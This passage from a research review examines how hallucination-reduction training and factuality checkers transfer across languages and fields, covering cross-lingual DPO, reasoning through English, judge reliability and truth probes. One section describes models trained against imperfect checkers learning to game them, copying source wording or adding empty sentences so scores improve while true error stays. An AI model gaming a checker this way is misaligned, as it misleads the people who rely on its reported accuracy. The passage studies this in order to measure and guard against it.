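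This should work because DPO uses only the order of the two answers. A judge can be too harsh in Danish and too generous in Italian without causing harm, as long as it ranks the answers within each language correctly. The results give this some support. For EuroLLM-9B, a European model, scores on standard tests changed little, but they rose in three languages outside the training data, by 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish. SFT on translated examples lowered the same scores by 5 to 8 points.

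Zhang and colleagues' main judge preferred the trained EuroLLM to the original on open-ended requests in all seven languages, with win rates between 54% and 58%. It found larger gains for a smaller model. A second judge found smaller gains, and rated the trained smaller model slightly below the original in Danish and English.

None of these tests measured hallucination, but their training method is relevant because VERI-DPO, the clinical method with the noisy verifier, builds its preference pairs in much the same way. If a verifier trained on English records could rank Spanish summaries correctly, it might be good enough to train a Spanish model even if its absolute error counts were wrong. This would be harder than ranking answers by general quality, because the verifier would have to notice errors such as a Spanish summary reporting a negative result for a scan that had only been ordered.

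### Reasoning in English and answering in Tamil

In *CCL-XCoT*, Zheng and colleagues try to transfer knowledge, rather than judgements, across languages. They trained two models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on English questions about Singaporean culture, then asked them about it in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. After this training alone, only 9% of Gemma's answers in Chinese were free of hallucinations, compared with 16% in Malay and 1% in Tamil. More than 90% of the hallucinated Tamil answers were unrelated to the question.

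The method has two parts. The first teaches the model to represent the same meaning in the same way, whatever the language. It takes a batch of $T$ English sentences $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and their translations $b_1, \dots, b_T$, and compares the lists of numbers that the model produces for them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(a_i, b_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp\big(\text{sim}(a_i, b_j)/\tau\big)}$$

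plus a matching term in the other direction, from translation to English. Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point the same way, and $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how sharply the loss separates right matches from wrong ones. Suppose a batch has two sentences, a sentence has a similarity of 0.8 to its own translation and 0.2 to the other one, and $\tau = 0.5$. The fraction is about 0.77, and the sentence adds 0.26 to the sum. The loss falls as each sentence moves closer to its own translation and away from the rest. The team used 100,000 sentence pairs per language, followed by 10,000 pairs of longer passages.

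The second part trains the model to reason in English when it receives a question in another language, such as Tamil. The model then writes a short answer in English before giving the final answer in the language of the question. The training data for this part contained 3,000 questions per language, which linguists checked.

| Hallucination-free answers | Gemma: Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Llama: Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
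|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in English only | 9% | 16% | 1% | 4% | 18% | 2% |
| Earlier method based on translated training data | 50% | 51% | 28% | 49% | 53% | 26% |
| English training plus retrieved passages | 53% | 50% | 30% | 58% | 52% | 31% |
| English reasoning | 48% | 55% | 38% | 50% | 41% | 43% |
| English reasoning and aligned sentences | 68% | 62% | 55% | 69% | 59% | 51% |
| Full method | 71% | 66% | 60% | 74% | 63% | 55% |

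The full method roughly doubles the success rate of the earlier translation-based method in Tamil. This is the most useful comparison because the models in the first row lacked the cross-language training that all the other trained models received. The trained Llama also beat the much larger Llama 3.1 70B from the start of this section, although the larger model had no special training on Singapore. The trained Llama still did much better in English (94%) than in Tamil (55%).

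The row with retrieved passages may matter most for summarisation, because the model received two paragraphs retrieved as relevant to each question, much as a summariser receives a source document. It still answered only 30% of Tamil questions without a hallucination. A source text helps little if the model cannot read it or the question properly, and retrieval may also have found the wrong paragraphs.

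Going through English could suit clinical notes, but a model that summarises a Tamil record in English and then translates the summary can make a mistake at either step. Zheng and colleagues found that small errors, such as wrong years and road names, remained after their training even in better-resourced languages. In a hospital, similarly small errors could be wrong doses or dates.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) also rely on translation in *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer*. They choose a subset of languages that transfer well to others and train the model to translate among them. They report that this makes the model more truthful across languages.

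### When the model knows both answers

Some differences between languages are not errors. If a public figure has two nationalities, a model may name one when the question is in English and the other when it is in German. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. He compared three approaches:

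- Persona prompting adds an instruction to answer from the perspective of someone from the relevant country or language community.
- Activation steering changes the numbers inside the model while it writes. It adds a fixed direction, calculated from the difference between answers typical of English and answers typical of the other language.
- A DPO adapter is a small set of additional weights. Its training pairs mark the answer typical of the other language as better and the English one as worse.

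The outcome measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of answers, which is 0 if each answer appears equally often in both sets and 1 if the sets share no answers. Suppose the model names one nationality in 80% of its answers to the English question and 20% of its answers to the German one, and names another nationality in the rest. The distance is then about 0.53, close to the German starting point in the table.

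| Distance from answers in the other language | Before | Persona prompt | Steering | DPO adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 |
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 |

These figures come from one of three ways of choosing the answer pairs. With the other two, steering or the adapter sometimes performed better.

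The approaches differed more outside the original test. Manev wrote 50 everyday scenarios per language, each with one option typical of the English-speaking world and one typical of the other culture. The unmodified model chose the other culture's option 32.7% of the time. A persona prompt raised this to 86.0%, but with steering or the adapter the rate stayed at about 33%. Steering also disturbed the model's answers on facts that had needed no correction. In one setting for Bulgarian, it moved the answers for 182 ordinary subjects further from the target and brought only 36 closer. The adapter left the answers on such facts almost unchanged.

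So the DPO adapter learned little beyond the preferences in its training pairs. This makes it seem less likely that a few preference pairs can teach a general habit, although the adapters trained on a small set of facts. The prompt's success suggests that the model already had much of the relevant knowledge and needed only a cue to use it.

Manev's study does not test factuality training, because both answers in a pair could be correct, and the main measure counts a shift towards the German answer as success even if that answer is wrong. A summariser, however, should report the same facts from a hospital note whatever language it writes in.

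### Clinical summaries in other languages

None of the experiments described so far trained a model on English clinical summaries and then counted its hallucinations in another language. *ASCRIBE*, the Thai system for consultation notes, is closest in subject, but its developers applied the same method to Thai data instead of testing a model trained on English data.

The other results tentatively suggest that a model trained on English hospital notes would keep part of its improvement in Spanish or German. Current models read both languages well, and training effects carried over to them fairly well in the puzzle experiments. Less of the improvement would probably carry over to Tamil or Icelandic. Models start with more errors in these languages, and some of those errors come from poor reading, which factuality training does not address.

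Even for Spanish the guess is uncertain, because a Spanish hospital differs from Beth Israel in its abbreviations, templates and drug names as well as its language. VERI-DPO lost most of its benefit between two collections from the same American hospital, so a poor result in a Spanish hospital might have little to do with the language. Researchers could separate the effects of language and hospital by testing the model first on Spanish translations of the American notes and then on real Spanish notes. A loss on the translations would point to the language (or to faulty translation), and any further loss on the real notes would point to the hospital.

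When a doctor and patient speak Spanish but the record must be in English, a tool that listens to the consultation has to translate and summarise at once, and a checker has to compare English claims with Spanish evidence. Automatic checkers may be least dependable in the languages where they are most needed. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) describes a factuality score that is reliable in English but much less so in lower-resource languages. For a first test in a new language, clinicians who speak it would have to count the errors themselves.

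## Tests of automatic fact-checkers in new fields and languages

A training method can be used in a new field or language only if a checker there can tell better outputs from worse ones. Most checkers still do better than chance outside the setting they were built for, but the balance between missed errors and false alarms changes in ways that are hard to predict. The evidence is weakest for low-resource languages.

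### What a weaker checker does to the training pairs

Two numbers describe a checker: the share of errors it catches, $c$, and the share of true claims it wrongly flags, $f$. Suppose a model writes two ten-claim summaries of the same lease, one with one error and the other with three. The table compares a good checker with a weaker one, assuming each checker's mistakes are independent.

| | $c$ = 80%, $f$ = 5% | $c$ = 50%, $f$ = 20% |
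|---|---|---|
| Expected flags, summary with one error | 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25 | 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 |
| Expected flags, summary with three errors | 2.4 + 0.35 = 2.75 | 1.5 + 1.4 = 2.9 |
| Expected gap | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Better summary gets fewer flags | 82% | 52% |
| Tie | 14% | 20% |
| Better summary gets more flags | 5% | 28% |

For summaries of equal length, the expected gap in flags is the difference in errors multiplied by $c - f$, which gives $2 \times 0.75 = 1.5$ for the good checker and $2 \times 0.30 = 0.6$ for the weaker one. The number of flags varies by chance, which can easily reverse a small gap. If the team drops the ties, the good checker mislabels about 5% of the remaining pairs and the weaker one about 35%. DPO then trains the model to prefer the worse summary in those mislabelled pairs.

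Keeping only pairs with a clear gap, as VERI-DPO does with its noisy verifier, is of limited help. Requiring a difference of at least two flags discards more than half of the pairs, and the weaker checker still gets 29% of the remaining pairs wrong. The filter is more useful when some candidates really are much worse than others.

False alarms also penalise longer texts. With the weaker checker, five extra true claims add one flag on average, the same number that two extra errors add. A team that trains its model to minimise the number of flags will therefore train it to write less.

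Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but systematic ones do not. For example, if a checker tends to flag paraphrases, the model can learn to copy the source text.

Researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors caught and the share of true claims accepted. It is 87.5% for the good checker and 65% for the weaker one. Since $c - f$ equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, it falls from 0.75 to 0.30, which removes more than half of the training signal.

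### Concept matching works only in medicine

MedCAT and UMLS-F1 depend on a list of medical concepts, usually the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) of the US National Library of Medicine. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical score of this kind, which replaces the terms in a summary and a reference text with concept identifiers and measures how well the two sets match. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share an identifier, so using one in place of the other does not lower the score.

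For leases, such a score would need a new vocabulary. Moving to another language may be easier because UMLS includes terms in several languages, though its coverage is uneven.

Even within medicine, simply matching concepts ignores how they relate to each other. For example, "the ultrasound showed a clot" and "the ultrasound showed no clot" contain the same concepts.

### Trained entailment models

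An entailment model classifies whether one text supports another. This task is the same in every field, so the model should generalise to new fields better than a list of medical terms would.

Early results were discouraging. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compared four automatic metrics, two based on entailment and two on question answering, with expert judgements. Linguists, attorneys and doctors marked unsupported sentences in summaries of 50 news articles, 50 legal bills and 50 medical articles. The highest correlation between any metric and the experts' marks was 0.59 for news, 0.30 for bills and 0.11 for medical articles, though the medical figure is unreliable because those summaries contained few errors.

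Newer checkers do much better. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested the trained entailment model MiniCheck and 12 prompted language models on 14 collections of claims. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. ClearCheck is the team's own small model, and the two prompted models in the table received nine worked examples.

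| Checker | General claims (AggreFact) | Scientific claims (SciFact) | Tables and other complex formats (CoverBench) | Several linked facts (HoVer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, prompted | 85.4 | 93.2 | 75.1 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, prompted | 79.3 | 92.2 | 68.5 | 78.3 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 59.3 | 74.9 |
| ClearCheck 8B | 81.1 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 |

MiniCheck did no worse on scientific claims than on general claims, but it scored more than 20 points lower on CoverBench. The kind of reasoning a claim requires seems to matter more than its subject. Adding about 25,000 synthetic examples with several linked facts to ClearCheck's training data raised its score by 7.5 points on CoverBench and 5.4 on HoVer, without lowering it on the other two collections. So a checker can improve on hard claims without data from the new field.

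These scores probably overstate how well the checkers perform. Before the test, the team removed about 42% of the original examples because the statements were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and it later corrected or removed others.

Older benchmarks can also make a checker look better than it is. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) analysed 24,100 examples from the popular LLM-AggreFact collection. Most required little more than finding the matching passage. They left out the roughly one in five examples where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, which may have been the harder ones. In one of the paper's examples, MiniCheck rejects the claim that water boils at 100°C because the document gives the temperature as 212°F. A checker could make the same mistake when a hospital note gives a dose in grams and the summary gives it in milligrams.

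### The same average can hide different mistakes

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five checkers on LLM-AggreFact without removing the difficult cases. MiniCheck 7B and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same average balanced accuracy (77.4% and 76.2%), but they often flagged different claims. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. MiniCheck's figures were nearly the reverse. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 60% on ExpertQA, lower than that of the weaker checker in the lease example.

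The checkers' estimates of error rates were also too high in some cases and too low in others, so no fixed correction would work in every case. On summaries of dialogues, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated one system's error rate by 12.9 percentage points, while two smaller MiniCheck models overestimated the rates of all the systems. On another dataset, all five checkers overestimated the rates.

Comparisons between whole systems were more reliable. In 20% of cases, MiniCheck was wrong about whether two systems differed significantly, and GPT-4 Turbo was wrong in 26%, but neither ever ranked the significantly worse system higher. This gives less assurance about preference pairs, which usually compare two single outputs and so average over far fewer claims.

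All five checkers relied heavily on shared wording between a claim and its source. Among the summary claims that overlapped most with their source, they caught only about half of the unsupported ones. They also rejected many supported claims that used different words. The invented ultrasound result is difficult for such a checker because most of its words appear in the note.

Long documents also cause problems for checkers. Some checkers split a document into pieces and search each one separately, so they can fail to find support for a claim that combines a fact from the first page with one from the last. When Godbole and Jia forced MiniCheck 7B to work this way, it accepted fewer supported claims. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tested six metrics on science fiction, legal and scientific texts. The metrics gave inconsistent scores to summaries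 that differed in wording but not in meaning. A hospital stay can produce dozens of notes, so both problems are likely to affect checks of discharge summaries.

There is less evidence on new languages than on new fields. Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Metrics for Multilingual Generation*, found that entailment models beat measures of word overlap across 19 languages but struggled in low-resource ones. mFACT, which learns from translated English judgements, was one attempt to address this problem. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, warn that detectors based on similarity of meaning can also struggle in low-resource languages and unfamiliar fields.

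### Typical errors differ by field

A checker can do worse in a new field even if it spots each type of error just as well. Suppose it catches 90% of invented additions and 40% of misreadings of the source. In a field where 80% of errors are additions and the rest are misreadings, it catches $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 80\%$ of all errors. If those proportions are reversed, it catches only 50%.

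Experts working with Ramprasad and colleagues found more errors overall, and more additions from outside the source, in news summaries than in legal and medical ones. Errors in the legal and medical summaries more often came from misinterpreting the source. The team suggests that models were trained on more news and add information from that training. The study used GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, which are both old, so the proportions may be different for newer models.

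Checkers' own mistakes vary by field as well. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a checker with one billion parameters and sorted its mistakes:

- With general claims, its most common mistake was to accept a claim because it shared words with the document.
- With scientific claims, 41% of its mistakes came from excessive caution. It rejected one claim about the "1,000 genomes project" because the document did not mention the number of genomes.
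- With mathematical claims, 43% were errors of arithmetic.

A larger checker might make different mistakes, but a fix for one field may well not help in another. Making a checker rely less on shared words, for example, would not help when it rejects a scientific claim because it is too conservative.

Some fields need different labels. People in conversation express opinions, which are neither true nor false. *VISTA* (2025) had annotators relabel 888 claims from four sets of dialogues, and the new labels suggested that earlier annotators had often failed to distinguish unverifiable opinions from questions of factual correctness. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a test based on Korean financial conversations, also covers wrongly refusing to answer and wrongly accepting a question. A checker that only compares claims with a source would miss a wrongful refusal, because a refusal makes no claim about the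 source.

### Claim-by-claim scores depend on the reference text

When Min and colleagues (2023) introduced FActScore, the automatic estimate of the overall score had an error rate below 2%. *FActBench* (2025) shows that this accuracy can carry over poorly to medicine. The table gives the percentage of facts that each method accepted in four medical tasks. The two middle methods checked facts first against the supplied text and then against outside references.

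| Task | FActScore | Entailment model | Model prompted to reason step by step | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 54.8 | 85.4 | 96.9 | 84.0 |
| Summaries for lay readers | 52.5 | 91.1 | 97.6 | 88.7 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 38.4 | 83.0 | 100.0 | 87.3 |
| Open-ended answers | 71.3 | 31.6 | 88.2 | 62.7 |

FActScore's ratings were far too low on the three tasks with a source text. It rated the open-ended answers highest, although experts rated them lowest, so a team using it to choose between kinds of output would have chosen the wrong one. The entailment model's ratings were within 5 points of the experts' on the first three tasks, but it accepted only half as many facts as the experts did in the open-ended answers. A close match in this table does not show that a method flagged the right facts, because missed errors and false alarms can cancel out in an average.

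VeriScore, which searches the web for evidence, errs mostly by labelling supported claims "unsupported". *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) audited 300 claims, comparing VeriScore's labels with labels that two annotators agreed on. The annotators confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. When the study used Wikipedia as evidence, they confirmed 76% of "supported" labels and 78% of "unsupported" ones. The sample was deliberately balanced, so these figures don't give error rates for ordinary text, but they suggest that training against VeriScore will often penalise claims that its evidence supports.

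In other languages, the reference text may be too short to support every correct statement. *Multi-FAct* (2024) adapted FActScore to several languages through translation and found that its estimates depended on the length of the Wikipedia article used as evidence. Non-English articles are usually less complete than English ones. If a short Swahili article leaves out a footballer's first club, a correct statement about that club counts as unsupported. The model then appears to hallucinate more in Swahili, and training on these scores would discourage it from mentioning the club.

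Better articles would not remove every scoring error. Chataigner and colleagues found that FActScore does not always give a text 100%, even when it checks the text against itself.

Summarisation avoids much of this problem because the source document is the reference, whatever the language. But the search for evidence can still miss relevant facts in a long patient record. *VeriFact* (2025) checks discharge narratives against the patient's electronic record, using up to 50 facts from the record as context. Its results were still improving at that limit, so some of its mistakes probably came from evidence the search missed.

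### Prompted language models as judges

A prompted judge needs no training data from the new field, and a team can describe that field's types of error in the prompt. Recent judges do well in several fields. *DocScope* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with human labels about 91% of the time on questions about long documents, with kappas between 0.77 and 0.79. In *Peerify* (2026), a test based on claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, automatic labels matched the human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims.

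When errors are rare, a checker can agree closely with clinicians and still miss every error. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, reports an F1 of 0.97 between a language model's labels and clinicians' labels on three datasets. About 95% of the sentences were supported, so a checker that approved every sentence would have a precision of 0.95, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.97. The paper warns that these values mainly reflect agreement on supported content.

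Rare errors also make a checker hard to test. If 5% of claims are errors, a sample of 300 contains about 15. If the checker catches 12 of those, its true detection rate could be between about 52% and 96%, so it might catch more errors than the good checker in the lease example or barely more than the weaker one. Clinical teams can add extra suspicious claims to the sample, but they must then correct for this when they estimate the false-alarm rate.

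Prompts can make a judge too lenient or too strict. In the *FActBench* table, the model that reasoned step by step accepted every fact in the answers from retrieved documents, while experts accepted 87.3%. *MedFact* (2025), a test on Chinese medical texts, found that some methods meant to improve reasoning made models reject correct statements too often. The best model came close to medical professionals at locating errors, with an F1 of 0.686 against 0.701, but the professionals also missed many errors or flagged correct text.

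*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad, 2024) found that models prompted to judge factuality may rely on what they already know instead of the reference text. Such a judge could approve a plausible addition that the patient's notes do not support.

### Judges in many languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether five models gave the same verdict when the same question and answer were presented in 25 languages. The average kappa was only about 0.3, and consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency.

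That number can be misleading because every answer in the test was a reference answer that the team treated as correct. Suppose a judge accepts 97 of the same 100 answers in each of two languages but rejects a different three in each. Its verdicts match on 94 of them, yet kappa is about zero, because two judges who each accepted 97% of answers at random would match about as often. One of the five models accepted 97% of answers to reading-comprehension questions but had a kappa of 0.30.

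The results for summaries are more worrying, because GPT-4o, the most consistent judge of summaries with a kappa of 0.54, accepted only 66% of the reference summaries. If all the reference summaries are correct, GPT-4o wrongly rejected about a third of them, but some may contain unsupported details, as physicians' summaries often do. The test included no wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how many errors the judges would catch.

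*Truth in Contrast* compared a newer judge with people who checked claims from biographies on the web. The judge agreed with them on 76% of claims in English, 86% in German and 83% in Hindi. These results are encouraging, but the German and Hindi samples had only 71 claims each, and the annotators read them in English translation. Translation errors could have hidden some disagreements or created others.

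Most multilingual studies check their judges even less. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) surveyed 33 papers that used such judges. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge for dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Fifteen papers each used judge models from only one family.

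The survey found consistent evidence that automatic judges were less reliable in the low-resource languages that researchers tested directly. In one study, they agreed less with humans in Bengali and Odia. In another, GPT-4 gave higher scores than people did when opinions differed, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. A lenient judge makes a model look more factual than it is, so the true gap between English and Bengali may be larger than the measured one.

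### People disagree too

All these tests use human labels as the standard, but the labels contain errors. Seo and colleagues judged 6.7% of the examples in their collection to be mislabelled and 9.1% to be ambiguous, after initial filtering. When they corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine checkers.

Agreement depends on the subject and the task. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts compared claims with full systematic reviews of medical evidence and agreed on 69% of the claims. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports 93% agreement on claims about diabetes and 44% on claims about biomedical alloys, though each figure is based on fewer than 15 claims. A checker that agrees with one of the two experts in the first study 69% of the time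 may be no worse than the other expert.

The choice of labels also affects agreement. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, uses only "correct" and "incorrect" because a neutral label caused most of the disagreements between annotators. Using two labels raises measured agreement but forces annotators to mark unclear claims as one or the other. In clinical text, these may be the claims that most need a doctor's attention.

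### Testing a model with the checker that trained it

A checker's mistakes do less damage if they stay constant. When the true error rate is $e$, the share of claims that the checker flags is

$$m = c\,e + f(1-e) = f + (c-f)\,e$$

The measured improvement is then the real improvement multiplied by $c - f$. A real drop of 10 points shows up as 7.5 points with the good checker and 3 with the weaker one. The transfer ratio does not change, because its numerator and denominator are multiplied by the same factor.

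Training against the checker breaks this assumption, because the model learns to write text that the checker accepts. Suppose a model writes 100 claims about a lease, 20 of them false. The weaker checker catches 10 of the false claims and wrongly flags 16 true ones, so it reports an error rate of 26%. After training, the model still makes 20 false claims but copies more of the lease's wording. The checker now catches only 6 false claims and wrongly flags 4 true ones, so the reported rate falls to 10% while the true rate remains 20%.

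In Ramprasad's experiments, adding harmless sentences with no content to a summary raised its score on most metrics. A prompted version of ChatGPT was the most robust. A model trained to score well on one of the weaker metrics could learn to add such sentences without becoming more accurate.

This may partly explain why VERI-DPO's own verifier measured a much larger improvement on MIMIC-III than GPT-4o did. A second judge helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. For example, two checkers that rely on wording shared with the source would both reward copying. Combining several imperfect metrics has the same limit.

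Godbole and Jia recommend testing a checker against human labels in every new field before relying on it. A team can also use these labels to adjust the score at which the checker flags a claim. In Godbole and Jia's experiments, this adjustment consistently brought estimated error rates closer to the true ones. If a model has been trained against the checker, some of the labels should come from text the model wrote after training, since the checker may have become worse at judging that model's output.

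## Signals of truth inside the models

If a model has one internal signal for "this is true" or "I know this", training on hospital notes could make its writing depend more on that signal, which would also be available when it summarises a lease. If it has a separate signal for each task, the training may strengthen one that plays no part in summarising leases.

Researchers have found signals that work across a fair range of subjects and, less reliably, across languages. There is much less evidence that a model's writing depends on them.

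### Reading a signal with a probe

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these activations whether a statement is true. Newman and colleagues used one to filter their training data.

The usual kind is a linear probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, define theirs as

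$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer when the model reaches the end of the statement, $\mu$ is the average of such lists over the training statements, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The weights $w$, one for each activation, come from training on statements labelled true or false, which does not change the language model. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call it a truth direction.

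Most of these studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round.

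AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks statements, so a probe with a high AUROC in a new field may still need a new cut-off. If its scores for statements about leases are all 5 points higher than those for hospital notes, a cut-off set on hospital notes may accept every statement about a lease.

### One signal or many?

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) describes training probes on many different datasets, because probes trained on one dataset often do badly on others. These probes generalised to new tasks, which the paper presents as evidence that the model represents truth in a way that is shared across tasks.

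Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, reached the opposite conclusion. They let four models answer questions freely and trained probes to predict which answers were correct. The signal was strongest at the words containing the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe there had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.71 at the end of the response.

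The team then tested each probe on nine other datasets, including mathematics, common-sense reasoning and film reviews. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this may not reflect transfer, because a much simpler method did about as well. That method used only the lowest score the model had given to any word of its answer when choosing it, a rough measure of confidence. The probes beat it mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. The team concluded that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

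That is a good argument against a deep universal truth signal, but it matters less for factuality training. Training can still use a signal of low confidence that works in any field, even if the signal is also visible in the model's output. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a reasoning model to make fewer false claims, and it improved largely by answering "I don't know" more often.

Both positions may be partly right. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all of these together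 did well on all of them.

Poor transfer between two fields does not prove that they share no signal, because a probe trained on one field picks up a mixture of general and field-specific features without separating them. To separate them, Ying and colleagues first removed the directions that worked for all kinds of statement. They still found directions that worked well for one kind and hardly better than chance for the rest.

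They also looked for a way to predict transfer from the weights of two probes, $w_A$ and $w_B$. The measure that worked best was

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary angle between the two directions explained 56%. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test statements. But it does mean that two truth directions can look almost unrelated and still rank statements in nearly the same order.

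### Negation and reasoning

Poulis and colleagues found that the answer also depends on the model layer. They trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes were nearly perfect on such statements from the fourth layer onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they classified negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost entirely backwards, with an AUROC near 0. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

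This kind of failure would matter in a hospital, where many important findings are negative. A probe whose output flipped whenever a sentence contained "no" would be useless for checking the invented sentence about an ultrasound that "showed no clot".

The type of task mattered too. Probes could identify true statements about a single city from early layers, but for arithmetic, or for counting how many cities on a list are in Germany, the signal appeared only in much later layers. Probes generalised less well as the number of steps in a task increased. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model only has to recall facts.

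Orgad and colleagues included questions that came with a passage, but left open-ended tasks such as summarisation to later research. These studies therefore provide more evidence about world factuality than about faithfulness.

### Detecting hallucinations in another language

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested whether a detector trained in English works in Arabic, and vice versa. Six models answered 772 questions in both languages from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and GPT-4o labelled the answers. The detector was a small neural network that used the changes in a model's activations from layer to layer, its attention patterns and its confidence in each word.

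The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Model | Arabic test, trained on Arabic | Arabic test, trained on English | English test, trained on English | English test, trained on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| SILMA | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
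| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Changing the language made detection worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Phi-4-mini, whose English detector did very slightly better on Arabic than its Arabic detector did. On average, the English detectors' advantage over chance on Arabic was about half that of the Arabic detectors, and the Arabic detectors' advantage on English was nearly two fifths that of the English detectors. SILMA's detectors did worse than chance when switched from English to Arabic and from Arabic to English.

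These results include some adaptation to each language. Arabic words tend to get lower probabilities than English ones, so a detector trained on English could mistake ordinary Arabic for a hallucination. To prevent this, the team rescaled the features of each language separately, in effect replacing each value with its rank among the values in that language. This needs no labels, but it does need a batch of answers in the new language. A hospital that used an English detector on Arabic notes without this step would probably get worse results.

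Results were more mixed when detectors were trained on one Arabic dataset and tested on another. Detectors trained on HalluScore did worse on the Arabic TruthfulQA questions than detectors trained on those questions, though mostly by a small margin. But four of the six detectors did better on HalluScore when trained on the Arabic TruthfulQA questions than when trained on HalluScore itself.

Alansari and colleagues suggest that HalluScore is harder and gives a less clear training signal. Another likely reason is that HalluScore contains very few correct answers for some models. Phi-4-mini's scores are what one would expect if it answered only about 9 of the 206 test questions correctly. A detector can't learn much from so few examples, and an AUROC based on them isn't very reliable.

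### Rotating other languages onto English

If the signal exists in other languages but in a different position, it should be possible to move it. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to judge 1,500 claims as true or false in eight languages. Llama-3B's verdicts in Arabic were close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.523, while a probe on the same model's activations reached 0.871.

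Across the eight models, verdicts averaged 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. The team compared verdicts with probes and estimated that a little over half of this gap comes from a weaker signal outside English, and the rest from the models making less use of that signal.

The team's method, RoSh (for rotation and shift), changes the activations while the model runs and leaves its weights alone:

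$$h \leftarrow (h - \mu_{\text{other}})\,R + \mu_{\text{en}}$$

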